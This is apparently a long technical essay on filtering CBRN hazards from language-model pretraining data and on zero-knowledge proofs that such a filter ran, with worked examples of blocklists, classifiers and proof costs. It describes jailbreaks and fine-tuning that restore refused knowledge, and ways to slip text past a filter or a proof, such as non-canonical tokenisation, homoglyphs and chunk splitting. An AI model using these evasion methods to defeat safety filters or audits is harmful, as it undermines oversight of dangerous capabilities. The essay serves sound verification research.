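# The trade-off between a hazard filter's quality and the cost of proving that it ran

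## Hazard filters and proofs that they ran

A hazard filter is a program that decides which documents to remove from a language model's training data because they could help someone build a weapon. Developers run it before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The simplest hazard filters are lists of forbidden words, and the most elaborate are neural networks that score every document. A developer can say that it ran a filter, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic tool, would let the developer prove that a particular filter ran without showing anyone the data. The amount of computation this proof takes depends heavily on the kind of filter.

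### Why developers filter before training

Web text includes material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a model that learns it can pass it on to people who could not have found or understood it alone. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*).

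A model trained on everything and then taught to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge. Users can extract it with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat the refusal) or with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that anyone can do on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, have not solved this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review the attacks on these methods and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Anthropic found that one unlearning technique only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it.

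Filtering acts earlier, by removing hazardous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. Safeguards added after training gave way more than ten times sooner, and the filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user pastes into the prompt. Filtering was also much less durable when Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. After removing viral proteins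 from the training data, they restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time, even in the largest model.

Most frontier laboratories nevertheless do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so outsiders should be able to check any filter used to justify publishing them.

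### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can currently see very little of how developers filter harmful content. In the model card for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered such content by reusing "the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). That sentence doesn't reveal what kind of filters these were or how much text they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining filtering for harmful content among its safety measures, but the steps it describes deal with duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements of several frontier developers and found none with precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how successfully.

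Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance* who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told Goldman that the large companies could certainly filter, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average developer's score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

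Testing a finished model does not establish whether a hazard filter ran. A model that fails a virology test may have trained on filtered text, or its developer may have suppressed the knowledge after training, which is much easier to undo. Reading the training data would be a direct check, but developers will not hand it over. Publishing the documents that a filter removed would also be harmful, because it would give readers a sorted collection of dangerous text.

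### Four kinds of filter

As a harmless example, suppose the dangerous subject is sourdough, bread raised by a home-grown culture of wild yeast, and the closely related legitimate field is ordinary baking. A web page contains this sentence: "Feed the jar rye flour every morning, and by Sunday it will raise a loaf without packet yeast."

A *blocklist* is a list of words or phrases, and the filter flags a document that contains enough of them. If the list consists of "sourdough", "levain" and "starter", the sentence passes because it contains none of them. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their filter flagged any training document with two or more of the terms.

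*N-gram matching* flags a document that shares a run of n consecutive words with any of a set of known hazardous texts. Suppose one known text contains the words "add rye flour every morning, and by Sunday the mixture smells sour", and a document repeats only the seven words from "rye" to "Sunday". The filter flags the document if n is 5 but not if n is 8. At either setting, it would miss the instruction if a writer rephrased it.

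The third kind uses learned weights. A *fastText classifier* is a small linear classifier that stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and short word sequence, averages the vectors of a document, and converts the average into a score. "Flour" and "loaf" occur in every bread recipe, and "packet yeast" suggests ordinary baking even though the baker here is to do without it. The sentence might score 0.5, so whether the filter removes it would depend on the threshold the developer sets.

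Here, a *neural classifier* is a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to score a document's hazard. It can have from tens of millions to billions of parameters. It computes a representation of each word from the words around it, so "without" can reverse the effect of "packet yeast", and a well-trained classifier might give the sentence 0.95.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, makes a similar distinction between keyword matching, which more easily removes specific facts, and model-based filters, which can also remove more abstract concepts. Model-based filters also cost more to run. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several filters for Anthropic. Matching a list of hazardous names was the cheapest, a fastText classifier cost orders of magnitude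 less than a small neural classifier, and prompting a large model to judge each document was too expensive for a whole corpus.

Developers can combine two kinds of filter in stages, so that a test that takes little computation sends suspicious documents to one that takes more. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist as the first stage, which cleared about 92 percent of pretraining documents, and had a neural classifier called ModernBERT-Large judge the rest. They estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent of the computation that went into training the model, so even a fairly good filter takes relatively little computation to run.

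### Recall, precision, F1 and threshold

Take 1,000 documents, 10 of them truly hazardous, and a classifier that gives every document a score between 0 and 1. The *threshold* is the score above which the developer removes a document. *Recall* is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter flags, and *precision* is the share of the flagged documents that are hazardous. *F1* combines the two:

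F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below, invented for the purpose, show one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Documents flagged | Hazardous among them | Hazardous documents retained | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

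At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 8 of the 10 hazardous documents and discards 12 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves F1 unchanged but lets three times as many hazardous documents reach the model. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, while someone worried about weapons will care more about the hazardous documents the filter misses. Accuracy would be an even worse measure, because a filter that flags nothing classifies 990 of 1,000 documents correctly.

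Researchers have set their thresholds with different aims. Rathi and Radford mostly chose the threshold with the highest F1. Chen and colleagues picked 0.939, where their model lost hazardous knowledge without a significant drop on harmless tests. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong filter" used only the blocklist, without a neural classifier to recover harmless documents, and it discarded 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

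So a crude filter can have high recall if its owner is willing to lose good text. Rathi and Radford similarly found that filtering with poor classifiers could still be highly effective if they lowered the threshold and used enough pretraining computation. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so the finding may not fully carry over.

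### WMDP, the usual test of the trained model

Recall and precision describe the filter, but they don't measure whether a model trained on the retained documents (those the filter leaves in) lacks the dangerous knowledge. Most studies measure that with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25 percent.

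WMDP uses proxy questions because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. The experts wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind, such as laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into an attack. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, four open-weight models scored between 61 and 71 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but none of them fully broke into any of ten practice machines.

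The multiple-choice format also means that a model can answer some questions correctly without the knowledge they test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the biology questions. They made a subset of 868 questions that excludes those three other models could answer from the choices alone, and a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

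Small differences in score can also sound large or small depending on the baseline. Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut hazardous capability by 33 percent. Raw accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would earn 25 percent, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is a drop of a third, but the model had little knowledge to lose.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the *prover*, convinces another, the *verifier*, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the developer is the prover, and the verifier might be a regulator or a customer. The statement is roughly that a named filter scored every document in the training set below its threshold. The documents are part of the *witness*, the private values that the prover knows and the verifier never sees.

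Such a system needs four properties. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about language model training, lists them for the case of an auditor. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement will fail, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge is the secrecy just described. Succinctness means that proof size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation.

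The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the data that would reveal any later change. Without one, a developer could run the filter on a clean dataset to satisfy the verifier and then train on a different one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that works this way. The model's provider commits to the dataset and the finished weights and proves that the commitments came from training. Auditors can then request the result of a function they choose, along with a proof of that result, and a hazard filter is one such function.

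Next, the prover has to express the filter as *arithmetic over a finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. In the integers modulo 7, for example, results wrap round at 7, so 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 3 = 1. Real systems use far larger fields, with elements of 31 to about 256 bits (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

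Field arithmetic is exact, and it makes cheating easy to detect. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If the prover encodes its computation as a polynomial and falsifies a single value, the polynomial changes, and a check at one random point of a field with p elements will miss the change with probability at most d/p. For a degree of one million and a 256-bit field, that is less than one in 10<sup>70</sup>. The sumcheck protocol uses the same principle to verify a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms in n short rounds, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms.

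Some steps are hard to express as additions and multiplications, such as converting capitals to lower case, comparing a score with a threshold, and computing the non-linear functions inside a neural network. For these the prover can use a *lookup argument*, a proof that every value used in the computation appears in a fixed table. For case conversion, the table could list each of the 256 possible byte values beside its lower-case form. Xia and colleagues note that the work of proving grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

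Proving therefore takes far more time and memory than running. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and one multiplication in a 256-bit field takes many narrower operations. A computer that only runs a classifier can discard each intermediate value after use, while the prover must account for every value, commit to it, and move it in and out of memory. In an example from Xia and colleagues, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total for a single fine-tuning step on a model of 7 billion parameters. Proving such steps takes about a thousand times as long as performing them.

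The verifier does almost none of this work, because it makes a few random checks on a short proof without repeating any of the computation. Xia and colleagues put typical checking times at milliseconds to seconds. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that the verifier does not need the private data either.

A regulator could therefore demand a proof at almost no cost to itself. The developer would pay for the proof, and the developer also chooses the filter. A blocklist needs little more than table lookups, and a fastText classifier adds up a few stored numbers for each word. A neural classifier performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token it scores, which means at least tens of millions per token, and the proof has to cover them all. Simpler filters are easier to prove, but the simplest ones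 let the sourdough recipe through, so a demand for proof could lead developers to choose worse filters.

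## Writing down the claim to be proved

How strong that temptation is depends on what exactly the developer has to prove. The verifier holds a commitment C to the retained documents, the threshold t, and the filter F (or a commitment to F, if the developer keeps the filter secret). The developer then proves this claim:

> The prover knows documents d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>n</sub> such that Commit(d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>n</sub>) = C and F(d<sub>i</sub>) < t for every i from 1 to n.

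In plain words, every document in the committed retained set scores below t under the committed filter F.

The usual way to commit to a large collection of documents is with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each document into a short string of fixed length, hashes those strings together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single string, the root, remains. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for verifying whole training runs. Before training, the developer would publish one hash that fixes the dataset, the model's architecture and its initial weights.

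The closest existing example comes from virus scanning. In *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language*, Raymond, Evers and colleagues proved that all 2,479 program files (747 megabytes) in a release of the Linux operating system pass a version of the public virus scanner ClamAV. The verifier sees only a hash of each encrypted file. The proofs took 54 hours on four large servers and cost $1,350.

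### What follows from the claim

Removed documents need no proof, because the claim covers only the documents the developer kept. If every document in a set scores below t, so does every document in any subset. The developer can therefore remove duplicates, spam or anything else without proving why. It can also run both a strong neural classifier and a blocklist, discard whatever either flags, and prove the claim only for the blocklist. The classifier's removals keep that claim true and leave fewer documents to prove it for, but the verifier learns nothing about the classifier.

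This works only for deleting whole documents. A later step that edits text can turn a passing document into a failing one, so the developer has to commit to the text as it stands after the last edit.

Being free to remove documents also helps when a proof fails. Existing provers convert a neural network to fixed-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the provers therefore verify a slightly different computation from the one a graphics chip performs. A document may score just under the threshold on the chip but just over it in the proof. The developer can fix this by dropping the document and recomputing the root, but only before training, because afterwards the document has already influenced the model. This limit matters for schemes like ZkAudit, in which the auditor chooses the function later.

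A proof of the claim is not evidence that F is a good filter. A filter that gives every document a score of zero satisfies the claim for any positive threshold. Raymond and colleagues use "malware free" to mean only that a file passes a scanner whose list of virus signatures is public. Their proof concerns an edited version of that list. They had to split about 11,000 signatures with variable parts into plain strings, and then delete 8,553 very short strings of the kind that cause false alarms.

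A secret filter is riskier still. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's declared architecture and parameter count but picks weights that reduce it to a much smaller computation, and the proof still passes. A developer could do the same with a hazard filter by committing to a billion-parameter classifier that gives everything a low score. The verifier therefore must see F or have separate evidence of its recall. It also needs a separate proof that training used only the retained documents, a problem that *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses.

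### What has to be inside the claim

F has to include every step between the committed bytes and the comparison with t. If a step is outside the proof, the developer can make up its result. A step can also be left out by accident. In a reworked version of zkLLM, a prover for language models, Xia and colleagues found that changing the model's weights did not make the proof fail, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

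The chain begins with the raw text, by which I mean nothing more elaborate than the bytes that training will use.

Suppose a scanned cookbook breaks the word "sourdough" across two lines, as "sour-" and "dough". A blocklist that contains "sourdough" won't match it. If the developer's software then rejoins broken words before training, the model trains on the recipe that the filter missed. Committing only to word counts or scores would be worse, because the developer could then score a muffin recipe and train on the sourdough one.

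Normalisation converts different versions of the same text to one form. If the blocklist contains "levain" in lower case, a page headed "LEVAIN" passes unless F converts capitals first. A page also passes if its author has replaced the Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or put an invisible space in the middle of the word, unless F normalises those changes too.

Tokenisation leaves a less obvious gap. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that ranks highest in a fixed table. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding a tokeniser's memory accesses, gives the example of "BPE" preceded by a space marker. The marker merges with "B", then "P" merges with "E", and no further merge applies. But other token sequences can spell the same committed text. A tokeniser might turn "sourdough" into "sour" and "dough",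 while a dishonest prover supplies "s", "our", "do" and "ugh". That sequence rarely if ever appears in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's score may drop below the threshold.

The proof must therefore show that the tokens are the tokeniser's own output. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a token sequence is the tokeniser's own output if and only if every adjacent pair in it is. A prover might therefore find it easier to look up each pair in a table than to replay every merge. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so the table would be very large unless the prover could compute its entries as needed.

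A classifier has to process long documents in chunks, and the claim must specify where the cuts fall. Otherwise the developer could submit only the first chunk and leave out hazardous text later in the document, or cut a forbidden phrase in half. Raymond and colleagues split files larger than a megabyte and proved that the scanner started each piece in the same state in which it finished the previous one, so it would still detect a virus that lay across a cut. A neural classifier carries no such state between chunks, but overlapping the chunks serves a similar purpose.

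The rule for combining chunk scores also matters. If one chunk in a hundred scores 0.95 and the others score 0.05, the highest score is 0.95 but the average is 0.059. The claim also needs to define document boundaries, because a developer could otherwise defeat O'Brien and colleagues' two-term blocklist by storing each sentence as a separate document.

Finally, the verifier has to know the threshold t, and the proof has to include the comparison of each score with t. A developer free to choose t after scoring could set it at 0.99 and keep a recipe that scored 0.95.

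### The cost that every filter shares

Whatever the filter, the prover has to show that the documents hash to the published root, commit to their text in a form the proof can use, and divide that text into words or tokens. Only then does the filter's own work begin. This gives the formula:

total proving cost = (number of retained documents × average shared cost per document) + (sum of the filter's costs over those documents)

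The second part is a sum because the filter's cost can vary from one document to the next, as in a two-stage filter.

The total cost can't fall below the shared cost, however simple the filter is. Suppose the shared cost is 100 units per document, and that a blocklist adds 1 unit, a fastText classifier 10 and a neural classifier 100,000. The totals are 101, 110 and 100,100. Replacing the neural classifier with fastText cuts the total by 99.9 percent. Replacing fastText with the blocklist then cuts the remainder by only 8 percent, even though the blocklist itself adds a tenth as much as fastText. A developer in that position would have little reason to accept the blocklist's lower quality.

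Raymond and colleagues found that their system needed 124 constraints, the elementary equations that a prover has to satisfy, for each byte of a file. It used 30 for matching, 60 for removing repeats from the list of scanner states before checking it against a public table, and 34 for encryption and hashing. The last 34, or 27 percent of the total, would remain even if scanning needed no constraints.

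The work needed to prove a hash computation depends on the hash function. Ordinary hash functions, such as SHA-256, BLAKE3 and Keccak, rearrange and combine individual bits. Processors do this quickly, but these operations are awkward to express as arithmetic modulo a large prime. Cryptographers designed Poseidon and its successor Poseidon2 to use field additions and multiplications instead. In *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, an undated set of measurements on a desktop computer, the Plonky3 prover proved Poseidon2 about 55 times as fast as BLAKE3 and 500 times as fast as Keccak.

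Newer provers have closed that gap. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) works in a binary field, whose elements are strings of bits, so bit operations need no translation. On a laptop, without using its graphics chip, the prover handled 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes a second. Setty reports that it is 16 to 38 times as fast as Plonky3 at comparable security.

| Hash function | Prover and machine | Operations proved per second | Text per second | Time for one terabyte |
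|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon2 | Plonky3, desktop | 833,000 | 25 MB | 11 hours |
| BLAKE3 | Plonky3, desktop | 15,000 | 1 MB | 12 days |
| Keccak | Plonky3, desktop | 1,600 | 0.2 MB | 53 days |
| BLAKE3 | BinarySpartan, laptop | 872,000 | 56 MB | 5 hours |
| Keccak | BinarySpartan, laptop | 287,000 | 39 MB | 7 hours |
| SHA-256 | BinarySpartan, laptop | 401,000 | 26 MB | 11 hours |

The last two columns are calculations that assume one operation takes in 64 bytes of text for BLAKE3 and SHA-256, 136 for Keccak and about 30 for Poseidon2. The desktop tests used four threads and the laptop tests used twelve cores, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

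These rates also depend on proving many hashes together. Setty's prover takes 6.2 milliseconds to prove a single SHA-256 hash of a two-kilobyte message, which is only about a third of a megabyte per second. But large batches need a lot of memory. In the desktop tests, Plonky3 used 4.5 gigabytes to prove the BLAKE3 hashing of about 4 megabytes of text, and the proof was larger than the text itself. A developer would have to split a corpus into parts, prove each one separately, and merge the proofs, as Raymond and colleagues did when they combined 2,954 proofs into one of less than 2 megabytes.

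A fast proving system is no use if its proofs expose the documents. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compared 15 proving systems on consumer hardware and found that seven of them prove a computation correct without hiding its input. Anyone using published hash rates to estimate the cost of a hazard filter should check that the prover hides its input, and how much that adds to the cost.

Hashing is only part of the minimum work, because the filter also needs the text in a form it can read letter by letter. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which a server took 463 seconds to commit to 268 million values (about 1.1 gigabytes) and prove one statement about them. If each byte of text occupied one value, a terabyte would take about 20 days at that rate, far longer than the hashing. They also list a reprogrammable chip that did such proofs up to 65 times faster, so the time could be much shorter.

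The computation needed to prove tokenisation is harder to estimate. *OTRO* describes tokenisation as a series of branches and table lookups for every character, which suits a prover much less well than the regular arithmetic inside a neural network. But the work is easy to divide. Modern tokenisers first cut text into pieces, roughly words, and *TokTier* (2026) relies on byte-pair encoding treating each piece independently. A prover could handle the pieces in parallel, and could perhaps prove a common word once and look it up afterwards. A blocklist needs only the division into words, so the byte-pair merges add work only for filters that use subword tokens.

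As this shared work shrinks, the choice between the filters that take little work to prove starts to matter again. If the 100 units in the example dropped to 5 while the work specific to each filter stayed the same, the blocklist would take 6 units in total and fastText 15, so switching to the blocklist would save 60 percent instead of 8. Something like this could happen, because a binary field speeds up hashing much more than it does a classifier's additions and multiplications.

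## Measuring how much hazardous text each filter catches

Proving that a blocklist ran takes much less computation than proving that a neural classifier did, so a developer choosing between them needs to know how much more hazardous text the blocklist lets through. O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence. They tested their blocklist on labelled documents and also trained models on the text that different filters left in. The models had almost equally little knowledge of hazardous biology whether or not a neural classifier followed the blocklist. This result is more reliable than the 98 percent recall they report for the blocklist itself.

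### How the blocklist was built

The hazardous examples were scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected because they contain the kind of knowledge the benchmark tests. Most of the harmless examples were papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues split the papers into training, tuning and test sets, and drew their terms only from the 15,231 hazardous papers in the training set. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list scientific keywords from each paper that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. They then used the same model to classify each keyword on its own, and kept those it labelled relevant to biological risk.

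That still left terms that are common throughout biology. To remove them, O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences across the hazardous and harmless papers were in the hazardous ones. They chose 40 percent by trying several values on the tuning portion. A term could therefore stay on the list even if it occurred more often in the harmless papers.

The final list has 6,178 terms. Many are names of particular viruses, but a random sample of 100 also includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a standard liquid for growing cells. Two terms are enough for the filter to flag a paper, so terms like these could easily make it flag an ordinary cancer paper.

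On papers from the WMDP collection and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had a recall of 98.0 percent and a precision of 58.3 percent, for an F1 of 0.73. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to the test, recall was 98.2 percent, but precision fell to 44.0 percent and F1 to 0.61. Other kinds of keyword filter also flag harmless text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a study of harmful content in web datasets, notes that they mistake educational text, such as medical discussions of self-harm, for text with harmful intent.

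### Why 98 percent is probably too high

The hazardous test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. The blocklist was not fitted to the test papers themselves, but they cover the same subjects in the same technical vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that a collection almost entirely of scientific papers represents the web poorly, so they had a smaller Llama model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and a news-style article. These rewrites make up about three quarters of the hazardous documents in the first test. But a lecture about a virus still has to name the virus, so the rewriting changes the style much more than the terms.

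The rewrites show that the blocklist works well on paraphrased text. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it missed about 194 hazardous documents in all. Even if all of these were rewrites, it caught at least 97 percent of the rewrites.

The web documents raise a more serious problem. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 of them as hazardous or harmless, but they chose all 75,000 from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The sample therefore could not include a hazardous page that the blocklist had missed, and the blocklist's recall on web text was 100 percent by construction. The results confirm this, since adding the web documents changes neither the number of hazardous documents missed nor the number of harmless documents correctly cleared.

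The sample can still be used to estimate the blocklist's precision. Llama classified 8,538 of the 74,865 documents, or 11.4 percent, as hazardous. ModernBERT-Large, the neural classifier in the second stage, classifies almost the same share as hazardous when its threshold is 0.5. If the sample is typical, about eight of every nine web pages that the blocklist flags are harmless, so its precision is far below the 44 percent measured in the test.

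These numbers allow rough estimates of the blocklist's possible recall on web text. Of 10,000 web documents, the blocklist flags 842, and about 96 of those are hazardous. It clears the other 9,158, and nobody has labelled a sample of them. If one cleared document in 1,000 is hazardous, the blocklist misses about 9 and its recall is 91 percent. If one in 100 is hazardous, it misses about 92 and its recall is 51 percent.

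A term list is most likely to miss documents that explain something dangerous in plain words, just as the list of baking terms missed the sourdough sentence. A list of English terms would presumably also miss most text in other languages, but this test could not measure that because the web corpus was in English.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the 98 percent figure that their blocklist probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents. That may be true of scientific papers, but the test doesn't establish it for the web. Measuring how often the blocklist clears hazardous web documents would take fairly little work. If a developer labelled 3,000 randomly chosen documents that the blocklist had cleared and found none hazardous, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared documents were hazardous. Anyone judging a blocklist should ask for this rate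 before asking for proof that the blocklist ran.

### What the second stage added

O'Brien and colleagues trained the second-stage classifier, a ModernBERT model, on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. They also tried two older models, BERT and SciBERT, and thought ModernBERT did better because it can read 8,192 tokens at a time. The filter splits longer documents into chunks, scores each one, and removes the whole document if any chunk is above the threshold.

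They set that threshold at 0.0105, so a document could be removed because of a chunk that the classifier rated about 99 percent likely to be harmless. They chose this value because it removed about 5 percent of the documents in one of their datasets. They report no precision or recall for the classifier or for the two stages together. But the combined recall can't exceed the blocklist's, because the classifier only checks documents that the blocklist flags. It can restore the harmless ones, but it may also restore some hazardous ones.

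Testing the trained models is a less direct but more practical way to measure the filters. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model with ordinary pretraining, followed by a much shorter phase called annealing, which contains more scientific text. They tried every combination of the two filters across the two phases. In the table, the first WMDP column gives accuracy on the 868 biology questions that resist guessing, and the second gives accuracy on the "cloze" version, which has no list of choices. The last column averages scores on four tests of general knowledge and language, including MMLU, a broad exam.

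| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP, robust questions | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

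Every filter worked, and on the cloze questions every filtered model scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the 868-question test, the model filtered with the blocklist alone scored 35.37 percent and the one filtered with two stages throughout scored 35.25 percent, a difference of one question. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test can't rank the four filtered models.

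The blocklist model did slightly worse on general knowledge than the two-stage model, averaging 55.5 percent against 57.4. More than half of that gap comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores seem to change easily. In a separate experiment, extra training on multiple-choice questions raised them by 8 to 10 points, while scores on most of the other tests fell slightly. Discarding so much harmless text therefore did little damage, and it may have done less than the averages suggest.

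Adding the neural classifier slightly improved general ability but didn't measurably reduce hazardous knowledge, which is good news for a developer who wants a filter that is easy to prove. Both versions of the filter started with the same blocklist, so this result doesn't show that a blocklist is as good as a neural classifier. O'Brien and colleagues never ran the classifier, ModernBERT, on the whole corpus, so it couldn't catch what the blocklist missed.

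Biology may also be an unusually easy subject for a blocklist, since its dangerous parts have long, distinctive names. The models were modest in size, and a larger model might learn more from the hazardous pages that remain. In that case, a difference in recall that had no effect here would start to matter.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of classifier directly. For their strongest candidate, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of harmful CBRN content and asked it to flag documents that matched. They also fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples, and trained a fastText classifier on single words and pairs of adjacent words. Another method used a "canary" model trained on hazardous text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled the canary's training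 text.

The prompted Claude model had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second at 0.94. FastText scored below both, but its score appears only in a chart and not as a number, so the size of the gap is unknown. This is unfortunate because fastText takes little compute, which makes it the filter that a developer asked to prove that filtering ran would most want to know about. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 for their list of hazardous names because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

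The scores also come from a rather artificial test. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated them. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the hazardous ones, a version of the same model without safety training answered questions from WMDP. All the documents were therefore tidy exam answers, and the two classes came from different exams. Real web pages include forum arguments, badly scanned manuals, and legitimate papers whose content is close to hazardous. A classifier could score very well on the generated answers and still make many mistakes on the web.

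That seems to have happened to the top scorer. It took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after the small fine-tuned model. Language models trained on data filtered by the small model alone performed worse on WMDP than those trained on unfiltered data, but with the second step added, the filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

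If the second step reviewed what the first had flagged, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, it could only return documents to the training data. Each hazardous document it wrongly cleared would undo some of the first step's work, which would partly explain the result. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prompted model cleared so many. Real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones on which it had scored 0.96, and harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model could learn it from examples. Neither reason explains why filtering would *increase* hazardous knowledge. The increase was small and may be noise, since the margin of error on these scores is about 5 percent of the difference between the unfiltered model's score and chance.

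They also tried running the list of hazardous names alongside the fine-tuned model, so that either could flag a document. This brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the model already caught most documents containing those names. They ended up using the model alone.

Other impressive figures for hazard classifiers come from similarly artificial tests. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration trained and tested a classifier on synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of questions about nuclear weapons with no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier reads users' chats, which are short and usually have a clear purpose, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a classifier would filter web pages.

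### Smaller models, and the labels they learn from

Proving that a neural classifier ran costs less when the classifier is small, and Rathi and Radford found that a small one can filter well enough, at least for medical text. Their main classifiers score individual tokens. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe, such as "references to health". They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation.

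They compared several language models by fitting a simple linear classifier to each one's internal representations:

| Underlying model | Parameters | F1 on test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-like model trained on educational web text | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of models, one reading in each direction | 61 million each | 0.880 |
| Larger pair, trained partly on medical papers | 224 million each | 0.894 |

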